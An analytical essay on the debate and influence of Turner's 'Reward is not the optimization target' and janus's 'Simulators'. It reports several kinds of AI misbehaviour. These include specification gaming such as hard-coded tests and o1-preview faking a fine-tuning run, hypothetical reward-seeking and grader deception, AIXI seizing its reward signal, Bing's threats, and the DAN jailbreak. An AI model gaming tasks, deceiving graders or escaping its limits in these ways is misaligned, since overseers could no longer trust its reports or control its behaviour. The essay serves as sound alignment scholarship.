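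This is a counterexample to an inference, not to a plan, and it does not settle whether reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers. Turner acknowledged this, saying that even if the essay is wrong and reinforcement learning does produce them, the argument from selection is too weak to show it.

He also replied more directly that if an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Selection alone therefore cannot favor reward over the things that always accompany it.

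The alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenged the weak point of this claim, the word "always". He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward seeking over time. He also thought the fact that people do not simply pursue reward was weak evidence for Turner's view, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward. He considered the comparison with evolution a much stronger argument for Turner's side.

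Lukas Finnveden described a case where pursuing reward would differ from pursuing the task in nearly every episode, rather than only in the rare episode where a robot reaches a button. If people grade an AI's answers, it can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the grader will rate highest than by working out which answer is best.

Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain as a model for AI, defended a softer version of Turner's view. He would have written that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, where Turner wrote that it won't. He argued that in the first few episodes, reward and task may coincide closely enough for an agent to end up wanting the task, the reward or both. If it wants the task, and becomes intelligent before the difference between the two becomes apparent, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Many training methods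 also penalize large parameters, so a slightly higher score isn't the only thing that shapes a network.

One commenter applied this argument to an AI that earns reward through human approval, and Turner endorsed the example. Training first strengthens the AI's honest behaviour. Later it realises that deceiving people would also earn approval, but that doing so would make it more deceptive, so it avoids deceiving them. Daniel Filan doubted this, because training in a complicated environment also rewards trying new things, which would lead the AI to try deception anyway. Turner expected the AI to become more selective about what it tries, as people do when they are curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime.

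Christiano and Finnveden seem to have the stronger argument about systems that people grade, because Turner's reply depends on the reward matching the task, which human grading rarely achieves. Their objection doesn't refute Byrnes's version, but that version supports a much weaker forecast.

Turner had also asked for a detailed account of how training would produce a reward optimizer, and Wei Dai, another forum member, supplied one. In his account, the agent receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about this number, notices that its own behaviour affects it, and considers whether raising it would be good. Even if the agent decides it wouldn't be, a small change to its parameters would reverse that decision and earn more reward, so training should favour that change.

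Pope objected that a policy gradient algorithm does not look ahead like this. It can only strengthen what the agent has tried, and this agent has never acted on the answer "yes". The user Vaniver replied that if the network already contains even a faint tendency to act on the number, the update will strengthen it. Turner thought that ordinary habits would usually already be earning the reward by then, leaving little for the update to reinforce, though he was uncertain. They disagreed about how real networks change during training, which none of them had measured.

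### Why the convergence theorems don't settle it

For some reinforcement learning algorithms, mathematicians have proved that the policy converges to an optimal one, which earns as much reward as possible. If such a theorem applied to real systems, training would turn them into reward optimizers by Turner's definition, because he defined a reward optimizer by its choices, and an optimal policy chooses the reward wherever reward and task conflict.

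Turner's example was value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state. Suppose that entering one distant state earns a reward of 100, and that the algorithm multiplies value by 0.9 for each step of delay. The first pass gives the neighbouring state a value of 100, the second gives the state one step further back a value of 90, and the third gives the state behind that a value of 81. If the best reward near that last state is only 10, an agent there will head for the distant reward instead. Turner pointed out that a person who acted this way would travel across the world to take drugs because the drugs would be extremely rewarding.

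People do not have to do this, because they don't meet the conditions of the theorems. Value iteration requires a model of what every action leads to. Algorithms that learn from experience have to try every action in every state, usually many times. A robot that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible agent leaves most of them untried, and those may include seizing the button. An agent that understood its training well enough might also set its own learning rate to zero, after which no reward could change it. The classic proofs also apply to tables with a separate entry for each state, whereas changing a neural network affects its behaviour in many states at once.

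Turner concluded that the theorems do not apply to real agents "even a little". One critic accepted that nobody can prove much about deep learning but didn't find this very reassuring. The critic argued that people design these algorithms to obtain reward, and that if perfect training would produce a dangerous system, imperfect training is unlikely to produce a safe one that is still highly capable. That is a reasonable point about risk, but it doesn't make the theorems evidence about what an agent will want.

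### Algorithms that plan

The policy gradient methods in Turner's example are model-free, which means they adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Model-based methods predict what each action would lead to and choose by comparing the predictions. Gwern Branwen objected that a system that plans this way, choosing the action with the highest predicted reward, obviously does optimize for reward.

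Turner's essay discusses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepted that AIXI would kill everyone and then stimulate its own reward signal forever. But he thought this had little practical relevance, because he knew of no real training method that approaches AIXI as it improves.

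Branwen and Turner disagreed about AlphaZero, which combines a network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible moves. Branwen argued that with enough search, every line of play ends in a finished game that the program scores by the actual reward, so errors in the network's estimates stop mattering and the network only saves time. He noted that Go programs like this will give up territory when they are ahead to make victory more certain, because their reward depends on winning, not on the margin. Turner replied that with the amount of search AlphaZero really does, much of its skill comes from the network's learned estimates, which may track something that had only correlated with reward in the past.

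Branwen's second objection was more damaging, because it applies even to model-free training. He described a machine with two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A policy gradient algorithm trains a simple network with no memory to pull the left lever. If someone then swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly reverses the habit. But if the same algorithm trains a network that has a memory and can see its past rewards, and the rewards are swapped often during training, the network learns to work out which lever gives the reward and pull it. Even after training stops and its parameters are fixed, this network responds to a swap by losing a few times, perhaps five, and then switching levers.

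The example shows that a training algorithm that does no planning can produce a policy that plans for reward, though Turner's readers might easily infer that it can't. Branwen used the essay's own analogy against it, pointing out that evolution doesn't plan either but produced people who do.

However, neither AlphaZero nor the lever machine tests Turner's definition, which depends on whether an agent would choose reward without the task. In both cases, obtaining the reward is the task. For example, no legal move gives AlphaZero the reward for winning unless it wins.

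Charlie Steiner proposed an experiment that does separate them. An agent in a small grid world does a simple task near its starting point. Later, in a distant part of the grid, a machine sets a row of buttons to show, almost always correctly, whether the agent succeeded, and the buttons determine the reward. If pressing the buttons at random usually earns a very bad score, Steiner expected a plain policy gradient agent to learn the task and never touch them, but a sizeable fraction of model-based agents to learn to set them themselves. Turner said he would make roughly the same predictions, so even on his view the forecast depends heavily on the algorithm.

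### Whose target?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought the title caused much of the trouble, because it implies that there is only one optimization target. He preferred to distinguish what the training algorithm optimizes from what the policy pursues, and to avoid asking what "the agent" optimizes. Biologists can say that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness without thinking that people do. Similarly, the textbook's sentence about maximizing reward reasonably describes the algorithm, while Turner's forecast is about the policy.

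*Two notions of a goal* (2025) draws a similar distinction between the success metric that shapes an agent's learning and the target states the agent acts to bring about. After training stops, the agent still pursues target states but no longer learns from the metric. In an agent that keeps learning, as people do, both processes run at once, which makes it harder to tell which one explains a given behaviour.

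Ngo expected most reinforcement learning researchers to give sensible answers if asked the question in his terms, and Evan Hubinger thought most alignment researchers already understood the point. Turner was less sure. He said a senior researcher had made this mistake when asked what a particular training run would produce, and that others agreed with the point in general but forgot it when they reasoned about specific cases.

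Chris van Merwijk, who had written with Hubinger on related questions, considered two people who agree that reward affects a policy only by reinforcing its behaviour, and that it does not put a goal into the policy. One still calls the reward function an "objective" and the other refuses to. Van Merwijk saw no disagreement between them about how any system works. Turner replied that the word misleads people about the mechanism, and compared using it to calling a blue cake red.

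Van Merwijk appears to be right that the two descriptions have the same consequences. That leaves Turner's claim about reward functions as a framework-level objection, which no experiment could refute. Its value depends on whether it leads researchers to ask better questions. Turner thought it did, and recommended that they stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and instead ask what kinds of thinking a given schedule of rewards would build into a network. Ngo warned against taking this too far. Rewarding an AI for lying will probably make it less honest, so catching more of its lies and correcting the reward is still worthwhile. Turner agreed about obvious cases like this one, but doubted that anyone knew which changes to the reward would improve the result in less obvious ones.

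A reply from May 2023 accepted a narrow version of Turner's thesis but added that the capabilities researchers who develop the algorithms do optimize for reward. They look for methods that earn more reward with less computing power and data, across more kinds of tasks. The essay's argument relies on the gap between what an algorithm is designed to do and what the models it trains do, and these researchers work to close that gap. The many refinements of policy gradients support this reply. Most replace the raw reward in the update with an estimate of how much an action adds to all future reward, which makes the policy better at obtaining reward.

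That is a good reason not to assume that what is true of today's systems will stay true. But the same researchers generally want high reward because it measures success at a task. If they noticed a robot pressing its own reward button, they would normally treat this as a fault and change the set-up. Their efforts therefore favour policies that score well, but favour policies that prefer reward to the task only where nobody notices the difference.

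### The two corrections

Turner changed the essay twice in ways that affect its argument. In the original version, Turner wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and concluded that an agent which doesn't think about reward before getting it will not become a reward optimizer, because there would be no thoughts about reward to reinforce. On 15 November 2022, Turner added a note that this account of policy gradients is not true in general. An update makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and it may do so by connecting parts of the network in a new way.

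The revised version of "Reward is not the optimization target" accepts that an agent that has never sought reward could start to, and claims only that the most direct route to seeking reward starts from decisions that reward already motivates. The revision weakened the argument from something close to a proof of impossibility to a judgement about what is likely.

The second correction, dated 18 September 2023, followed an exchange with Branwen, who had asked in what sense a tree search does not optimize for reward. Turner answered that it does. He then looked at the essay again, found that it had never clearly stated its scope, and added a line near the top to limit it to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, resembles the worked example above, and PPO is a later refinement that developers have used to train language models.

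It is unclear how much this line narrows the essay's claim. The essay still says later that the main lessons probably apply to reinforcement learning in general, and Turner later told Branwen that the analysis was limited to the model-free case but the lesson was not. He also kept the title, which doesn't mention any particular kind of algorithm.

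## How far did the two essays change the discussion?

People can read an essay without citing it, cite it without agreeing, and use its terms without knowing their source. Occasionally an essay also changes what researchers build or measure. "Simulators" had more readers and citations than the reward essay, and its terms spread more widely. The reward essay ranked higher in LessWrong's annual review, but many researchers still take seriously the danger it argued they should stop focusing on.

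### Readers and voters

A LessWrong post's karma is the total of its readers' votes, with established users' votes counting for more. In December 2023, during the forum's review of posts from 2022, a post called *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* listed posts with their karma and the number of other posts that linked to them.

| | "Simulators" | "Reward is not the optimization target" |
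|---|---|---|
| Karma, December 2023 | 612 | 341 |
| Links from other posts, December 2023 | 127 | 62 |
| Place after the review's nomination round | 3rd | 5th |
| Place in the review's final vote | 15th | 5th |

"Simulators" was newer than the reward essay but had nearly twice the karma and slightly more than twice the links. It had about 21 links per 100 karma, and the reward essay had about 18. Because these ratios are similar, the link counts add little to what karma already shows.

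Some people learned the argument of "Simulators" secondhand and are not counted in either figure. Scott Alexander summarized it for his blog's readers in *Janus Simulators*. Another blogger sent the essay to friends, decided it was too dense and roundabout for them, and wrote a shorter version about ChatGPT.

Voting in the annual review takes more effort than upvoting a post. The rules in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* required voters to at least skim a post's reviews before finalising their vote on it. LessWrong users published 5,330 posts in 2022, and 168 of them reached the final ballot by getting enough preliminary votes and at least one written review. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 333 people took part. The reward essay came fifth and "Simulators" came fifteenth (numbers 4 and 14 in the published list, which counts from 0).

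Voters could rate a post as good (about 1 point), important (about 4) or extremely important (about 9), or they could vote against it. Since the scale measures importance, a high ranking does not show that voters agreed with a post. A voter who accepted Turner's point about definitions but rejected his forecast could still have given the essay the top rating.

RobertM's *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase* (2023) listed "Simulators" in third place when the nomination round ended. The essay later fell, but the results don't show who changed their mind or why, so they can't establish that the critical review by Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, caused the fall. His review also drew defences of the essay, and a post's final place depends on how every other post does. Large moves were common, and the post that stood fifteenth after nominations finished forty-ninth. Voters cast 5,007 votes,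 an average of about 30 per post, so a few strong votes could probably have moved a post several places.

The voters were also a narrow group. The 121 people with at least 1,000 karma made up 36% of voters but cast 56% of the votes. They had chosen to spend a lot of time on one forum and chose which of its posts to read, nominate and rate. Their votes are good evidence of what the forum's regular users valued, but they don't show how many alignment researchers had read either essay, and they are even weaker evidence about the rest of machine learning.

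### What a link counts

The forum page for *Reward is not the optimization target* lists the posts and comments that link to it. At least ten of the posts are from 2026, so people were still citing the essay almost four years after it came out, while most posts in the field drop out of discussion within weeks.

The same list shows that links are only a loose measure of influence. Six of the linking posts are Turner's own, mostly about why agents might seek power. They date from between December 2019 and January 2022, before the essay existed, so he must have added the links later. Several of his later posts are on the list too. The list also includes the December 2023 link count, the announcement of the review's nominations and the review's results, so a post popular enough to appear in a ranking gains more links from the ranking. Some posts appear twice because their authors also published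 them on a sister forum.

Critics also link to the essay. The May 2023 reply arguing that reward is the optimization target of capabilities researchers does so, as does Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026. *Fitness-Seekers* observes that the AI safety community often treats a reward-seeking AI as a central example of a misaligned one. Turner had written in 2022 that he saw no strong reason to keep focusing on the hypothesis that AIs would optimize reward, but researchers kept citing the essay without following this advice.

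### From the forum into academic papers

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the best-known academic paper to use the ideas in "Simulators", came out eight months after the essay. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds offered two metaphors for talking about chatbots without treating them as people. In the simpler one, a chatbot plays a single character, as an actor does. In the other, which they credited to janus, it maintains a "superposition of simulacra", a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

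They explained the second metaphor with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. The chatbot never chose one, and according to the paper it doesn't choose a single character either. Shanahan and his co-authors noted that a chatbot could keep its answer consistent by writing its choice in a hidden note.

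Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, so the paper brought the vocabulary to people who would not have looked for it on LessWrong. The paper is weaker evidence that the essay changed anyone's mind. Reynolds and McDonell had already described a model's possible continuations as a branching multiverse in a 2021 paper, which Shanahan and colleagues cite alongside janus. Shanahan and colleagues also said they aimed to develop a vocabulary, and they took no position on whether a model represents simulacra internally.

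The academic paper was less cautious about the network itself. It said that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own and does not play characters to serve its own ends. In "Simulators", this claim depended on the assumption of inner alignment. A reader who knew only the academic paper could easily mistake the assumption for a finding.

*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023), a University of Amsterdam position paper for a symposium of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, is a similar case. It restates janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, cites several other forum posts by janus and associates, and reproduces figures from one of them. But its central "simulator hypothesis" is that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the causal processes that produced the text. Habryka attacked this reading of "Simulators", and Charlie Steiner rejected it while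 defending the essay.

Their paper also proposes that alignment researchers change what they work on and study how to align simulacra, how a trained predictor might develop goals of its own, and how to align the agents that people make from predictors by further training. The essay clearly shaped this research agenda, although a short position paper doesn't commit anyone to carrying it out.

By 2024, terms from "Simulators" were reaching people second-hand. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) uses the idea of a model as a simulator to explain why giving it a role helps it hold a conversation. On this account, the model contains a huge number of simulacra, and the prompt makes it favour the ones that suit the task. The paper credits the idea to Shanahan and colleagues, so a count of citations to "Simulators" could easily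 miss this paper.

Two years later, the idea had a settled name and a standard pair of citations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which asks what in a language model could count as an individual mind, calls it "the simulator view" and credits it to janus and to Shanahan and colleagues. The idea had become part of the literature, whether or not the people citing it thought it was true.

### What researchers did differently

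A citation in an introduction takes little effort to add, so it is weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence is a study whose question, definitions or method would make little sense without the idea it cites. A few publications from 2026, some of them from AI companies, come close to meeting this standard.

In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), G. and Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, asked whether janus's description of a base model still holds after post-training. Pretraining does not reward a model for recognising its own writing, but post-training mostly adjusts the assistant's replies, often according to how well they work. They suggested that a model might then stop merely predicting the assistant and begin to treat the assistant's words as its own actions, which they called enaction.

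They tested this with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The earlier 70/30 split between "tea" and "coffee" has an entropy of about 0.61, and complete certainty has 0. Five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and then each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. A base version of one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, showed almost no difference. The effect was also absent in the smallest post-trained models and grew with size.

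G. and Lindsey read this as a shift away from simulation. Their interpretation goes further than the measurements, because they found that even a base model becomes more confident as it reads text that is unsurprising to it, as a model's own text usually is. For the essay's influence, though, it matters more that they measured change from a simulator, when the usual starting point in 2022 would have been an agent.

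*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) goes further by building a training method on the idea. It cites janus first among its sources for the hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate the personas in their data. If that is right, post-training assembles the assistant from pieces of many people's characters, and the assistant may inherit values no developer intended. The paper therefore proposes to start shaping the assistant's character during pretraining.

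This is the strongest evidence that "Simulators" affected practice, but it doesn't show that the work depended on the essay. The paper also cites later writers for the same hypothesis, including the Anthropic researchers behind the persona selection model. Anyone who spent enough time with base models might have arrived at the idea. Citations show only whom researchers chose to credit, and there is no way to test what would have happened since 2022 without the essay.

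The reward essay had a narrower effect on research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It cites Turner for the single point that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. The study needs this distinction between earning reward and seeking it, since otherwise every well-trained model would count as a reward-seeker.

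However, Højmark and colleagues credited the idea of a reward-seeker to other writers, and their main result, that a model sided with its grader more as training went on, fits poorly with Turner's forecast. They used his distinction to study the behaviour he had thought unlikely to dominate. Their shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), keeps the distinction but does not mention Turner. People can stop attributing an idea once it becomes ordinary, so its citations can fall while it remains influential.

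### The exchange with Yoshua Bengio

Turner thought the reward essay had not spread far enough. In the annual review, he called it his most important post of 2022 but regretted writing it in the forum's jargon, which he thought had limited its reach. He said people still often made the mistake it describes, and his main example was the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Bengio gave a talk at an alignment workshop with a slide that Turner took to mean that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward. Turner challenged this during questions, and by Turner's account, Bengio was incredulous that he disagreed. They talked afterwards and Turner sent Bengio the essay, but Bengio disagreed with it too.

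A commenter thought Bengio and Turner might have meant different things. Bengio may have meant that training searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible, and Turner that the policy it finds need not have reward as its goal. Both claims can be true, and the distinction between them is the same one Richard Ngo made.

Turner replied that he was fairly sure Bengio had meant the trained policies and was describing how they would behave in situations unlike their training. The next slide cited a paper arguing that advanced agents would interfere with how they receive reward, which is a claim about agents' behavior. Turner added that Bengio later seemed to retreat from the claim, but in a way that did not fit the slides and left Turner unsure what Bengio believed.

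The story comes only from Turner, and the slides support his reading. But if the commenter was right, the essay had failed to convey its central distinction to one of the most experienced researchers in the field.

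## Did new words do the persuading?

Turner and Bengio may have been discussing different things, because "maximizing reward" can describe either a training algorithm or the model it produces. In their 2022 essays, janus and Turner both attributed mistakes of this sort to words. janus thought people had overlooked something important because it had no name, while Turner thought a familiar name had misled them.

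### A name for powerful predictors

The word "agent" suggests certain properties, so people can start working out what a very capable agent would do. janus pointed out that no such word existed for a model trained to predict text extremely well. According to "Simulators", the lack of a name both resulted from neglect of such models and contributed to it, because people struggle to discuss, and perhaps even to think about, what they cannot name.

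janus listed what the word "simulator" makes easy to see. A simulation can contain several characters at once, and a perfect simulation can contain fools. It develops from its starting conditions, so the prompt obviously matters. It also runs in steps, so it is no surprise that a model does better when it writes out its reasoning. A physics simulation can show events that never happened, which suggests that a language model can do more than repeat its data. People who had used GPT-3 for hundreds of hours knew these things already. A single word could give newcomers much of what they had learned, and this is the best case for the vocabulary explanation.

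janus also tried the word out on GPT. Given short definitions of agents, oracles, genies and tools, followed by the heading "Simulators", the model wrote that a simulator generates "realistic models of a system" and has no aim except realism. janus took this as a sign that the name suggests the right meaning. But it also suggests the meaning that Habryka later attacked, in which the network contains a working model of the world.

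Psychologists have found that names can have this effect. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, gave 160 adults stories about odd behaviour. In one, a man takes a painting from his office because a colleague jokingly told him to. Some participants read that he had a tendency to imitate people and obey commands, while others read the same explanation with an invented name for the tendency, "Depathapy". The name added no information, but participants rated the explanation 4.40 out of 7 with it and 3.40 without it.

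The gap was smaller (4.08 against 3.74) in an experiment where both versions stated that the condition caused the behaviour. Giffin and colleagues concluded that people who hear a name assume there is a cause behind it. Readers who learn that GPT is a "simulator" may similarly assume that something inside the network is running a simulation. Names also have benefits, and Giffin and colleagues cite evidence that adults learn named categories faster than unnamed ones.

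A related study, *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, found that laypeople and mental health professionals prefer explanations that contain a commonly used label, even when the explanation is circular. This preference could help an established term survive, but it cannot explain the first response to "Simulators", when the term was not yet established. The word did not originate with janus, who acknowledges in the essay that people already spoke of GPT-3 simulating characters and websites. The essay's contribution was to make "simulator" a category alongside "agent" and to argue for the change.

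### Taking a word away

Turner proposed the word "cognition-updater" to remove the pleasant associations of "reward". In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he used the new word to retell the story of the trash-collecting robot and its button. He then asked why the robot would press the button, so readers who had thought the answer was obvious had to work it out.

The new term also has its own associations, though. Hardly anyone would want a "cognition-updater", so the term makes reward-seeking sound stranger than it may be. The word "reward" also can't be the only source of the confusion. Turner's appendix quotes a well-known survey that describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximizes "some long-run measure of reinforcement". That phrase doesn't sound pleasant, but a reader can still mistake what the algorithm does for the trained policy's goal.

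The best testimony about the essay's wording comes from Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed it for LessWrong's annual vote. He had first come across the problem of what trained models pursue in a 2019 paper and its popularizations. In that paper, the training algorithm is the "base optimizer", and a trained model that does its own optimizing is a "mesa-optimizer". Each has its own "objective", so there are four terms to learn. Järviniemi could repeat the terms, but he didn't understand the problem until he read Turner's essay some months later.

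He credited the essay partly with avoiding those four terms and partly with its blunt treatment of the word "reward", which he said had misled him. His account shows that wording can matter a great deal, but the essay helped him by giving him fewer technical terms to learn. He felt it meandered and didn't find it especially clear, although he couldn't say how to put the point better. He later withdrew the review and then reinstated it.

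Turner thought that the forum's jargon had limited the essay's reach. The term "cognition-updater" did not catch on. Järviniemi, in a private version of the lesson, called reward a "cognition-modifier". The 2026 research on the subject uses the terms "reward" and "reward-seeking", as Turner still does.

### The same argument in plainer words

In December 2022, five months after Turner's essay, a post called *Models Don't "Get Reward"* restated part of it in what its author considered clearer language. The post rejects the common comparison with training a dog, which learns to sit because it wants biscuits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never receives anything like a biscuit, because only the training algorithm uses the score. The post instead compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only the ones that do.

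The post uses the breeding picture to explain an experiment with a video game called CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agent still ran to the right. The breeding picture accounts for this because training had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally. The result is puzzling if one thinks the agent had wanted the coin.

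If vocabulary had been the main attraction, a plainer version should have done worse. The plainer post has 353 karma, slightly more than Turner's essay had in December 2023, but it did much worse by other measures. It came 39th in the annual review, where Turner's essay came fifth, and fewer than 30 posts and comments link to it, compared with more than 200 for Turner's. However, it credits Turner's essay in its opening lines, so anyone who wanted to cite or reward the idea had a good reason to choose the original. The similar karma suggests that readers liked the argument about as much without Turner's terms.

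Plain language can also mislead. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* says it should be obvious that a trained model's goal will not be to get more reward, because the model doesn't even see the reward. That does not follow, because people can pursue things they never observe, such as a good reputation after their death, and a model may be able to infer how a grader will score it. A commenter also pointed out that developers can give a model its reward as an input, even if they usually don't. Turner was more careful in his longer essay, where he allowed that agents might come to value reward somewhat.

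The terms in "Simulators" were more successful, reaching researchers who had apparently learned them second-hand. The vocabulary explanation predicts this, but it also predicts that the idea would weaken when the words changed, and it hasn't. Researchers have largely replaced "simulacrum" with the ordinary word "persona" while keeping janus's distinction between the network and its characters.

### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

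The old term "reward hacking" caused more trouble for Turner than his new one. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined reward hacking to cover two kinds of behaviour. One is specification gaming, in which a system scores well through an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. The other is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function to always return the highest possible number.

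By 2025, users of coding models often saw specification gaming. Turner said Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut corners more than any other model he had used. People called this behaviour reward hacking and asked him whether it refuted his essay. It did not directly refute the essay, which was about systems that would choose reward even if it came without the task. The goal of a model that hard-codes test answers might be reward, but it might only be to make the tests pass.

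Turner nearly made the same mistake. He drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong, then remembered that the essay made no prediction about specification gaming. A term that could mislead him about his own essay could certainly mislead his readers. This is strong evidence that words affect what people conclude, although here an old word made the essay look weaker than it was.

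Turner thought that few people would have seen a refutation if the usual phrase had been "specification gaming". That may be too hopeful. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post from March 2026, treats the two phrases as interchangeable and equally unclear. It proposes a different division:

- In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces behaviour that scores well but that the developers did not want. In one example, a boat in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting power-ups.
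- In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task it has been given in words. For example, researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. It had the program copy an existing model and add random noise, to make it look as if fine-tuning had taken place.

Exploiting a training reward and cheating on a task can each happen without the other. A model may learn to flatter people because graders liked flattery, without cheating on any stated task. After training on documents about reward hacking, a model may also start to cheat on tasks even though nobody rewarded it for cheating. In the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a reader quoted the evaluation group METR, which follows custom in calling all such cheating "reward hacking" but notes that models aren't rewarded for their scores on its tests.

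Turner divides the cases by what the system is seeking, while the 2026 post divides them mainly by how the behaviour arose. According to the post itself, its two categories would nearly merge in a model that actually sought reward, because getting a high score would then be the task. The best vocabulary therefore depends partly on what models turn out to seek, and nobody can settle that by choosing words. Neither proposal has fixed common usage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly, which covers both flattery and hard-coded tests, regardless of motive.

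### Specialized terms and citations

Research on academic papers gives some idea of how much vocabulary usually matters. In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) studied 21,486 articles about caves, which geologists, zoologists, anthropologists and others study, each with their own terms. Kornei (2021) reported in *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* that Martínez and Mammola took about 1,500 terms, such as "polje" and "vuggy", from glossaries and review studies, and calculated what share of each title and abstract the terms made up. Papers with a larger share had fewer citations, and no paper with more than 450 citations had any of the terms in its title.

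Larger studies have found the opposite. Weinberger, Evans and Allesina (2015), in *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, analysed more than a million abstracts from eight disciplines. Abstracts with fewer common words had more citations, after controlling for the journal, the article's age and the number of authors. The researchers suggested that search engines find abstracts with specific terms more easily. That advantage matters less on a forum where readers can find posts on the front page. Sienkiewicz and Altmann (2016), in *Impact of lexical and sentiment factors on the popularity of scientific papers*, studied 4.3 million papers and also found that those with more complex abstracts tended to have more citations.

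Part of the conflict may come from treating all jargon alike. *Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) separates words that belong to one field, such as "mesa-optimizer", from ordinary words that a field uses in a special sense, such as "simulator", or "bias" when electronics engineers use it for a voltage. Across about 556,000 computer science abstracts, papers with more field-only words tended to have fewer citations (a coefficient of −0.87), while those with more special senses tended to have more (0.71). In a regression of this type, a rise of ten percentage points in field-only words would correspond to about 8% fewer citations, and the same rise in special senses to about 7% more. Both kinds of jargon were associated with less influence on other fields.

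This pattern fits the two essays fairly well. An ordinary word used in a new sense spread, while Järviniemi struggled with "mesa-optimizer" and few people adopted "cognition-updater". But the pattern comes from correlations among academic abstracts, and authors who use unusual words may differ in other ways. The effects are also small. Weinberger and colleagues found that a large change in any one feature of an abstract was associated with a difference in citations of at most about 7%. Differences of that size cannot explain why two essays stood out among more than 5,000 posts in a year.

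### Replacing the word with a neutral one

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* ends with an exercise that could test whether new words did the persuading. The reader rewrites an argument about AI without the word "reward" and checks whether it has become more or less convincing. The replacement should have no associations, which rules out "cognition-updater", but the letter R could stand for the number the grader returns.

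The claim "the algorithm used R to change this policy, so the policy wants R" no longer sounds true by definition, and Turner's point about definitions still holds. But the new wording does not support his forecast. Christiano's objection becomes "a policy that works out which actions earn a high R will tend to earn a higher R, so training will favour it", which is as strong as before. Turner's question about why a robot would press the button also becomes somewhat less persuasive, because the answer now clearly depends on whether training has produced a policy that acts to raise R.

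The neutral replacement for "simulator" is "text predictor". Most of janus's list still holds with this term, as Zack Davis suggested when he imagined the essay with a made-up word. A text predictor can continue a story with several characters, and a good one will predict a fool's mistakes. Its output depends on the prompt, and it can use the reasoning it has already written. But the fact that a network predicts text doesn't imply that it contains a realistic model of the system that produced the text. Some networks may contain one, but showing this requires evidence from inside them.

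The test shows which claims depend on a word, but it doesn't show what persuaded people in 2022. An experiment like the one by Giffin and colleagues could provide better evidence. Some readers would get "Simulators" as janus wrote it, and others would get a version with "text predictor" in place of "simulator". If both groups accepted the points about characters and prompts equally often, but the first group was more likely to believe that the network runs a model of the world, then the word would have been most persuasive for the claim that the essay supported with the least evidence.

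## Did language models behave as "Simulators" led people to expect?

Readers in 2022 could easily test what "Simulators" said about characters, though they could not see whether GPT-3 contained a model of the world. *Goodbye, Shoggoth* (January 2024), a LessWrong post that builds on the essay, says that a base model given only a question might write an answer, several conflicting answers and an argument, an insult, or the rest of a web page where the question is still unanswered. Given an instruction, it might write a promise to start after the weekend. Users soon learned to add the first word or two of an answer, which made a real answer much more likely.

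OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months after the essay appeared, so the first language model many people used was a single polite assistant. Scott Alexander summarized the essay in January 2023 and explained the assistant as what remains when training punishes a simulator for producing bad characters. The RLHF Book, an online text on post-training, describes this version of the idea as the closest to its own account.

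A month later, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Will Petillo, introducing an interview about simulator theory, recalled that the chatbot had threatened a user after learning his name, refused to admit a simple mistake while insisting it had been a "good Bing", and claimed to have hacked its developers' webcams. People also got round ChatGPT's refusals by telling it that it was DAN, a character who could "Do Anything Now".

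The slips are weak evidence for the essay, because a supporter could easily explain them as one character giving way to another, but could also explain a chatbot that never slipped. A proper test needs a prediction of which character will appear and under what conditions. Experiments from 2025 onwards came closer to such a test.

### Bad code and bad characters

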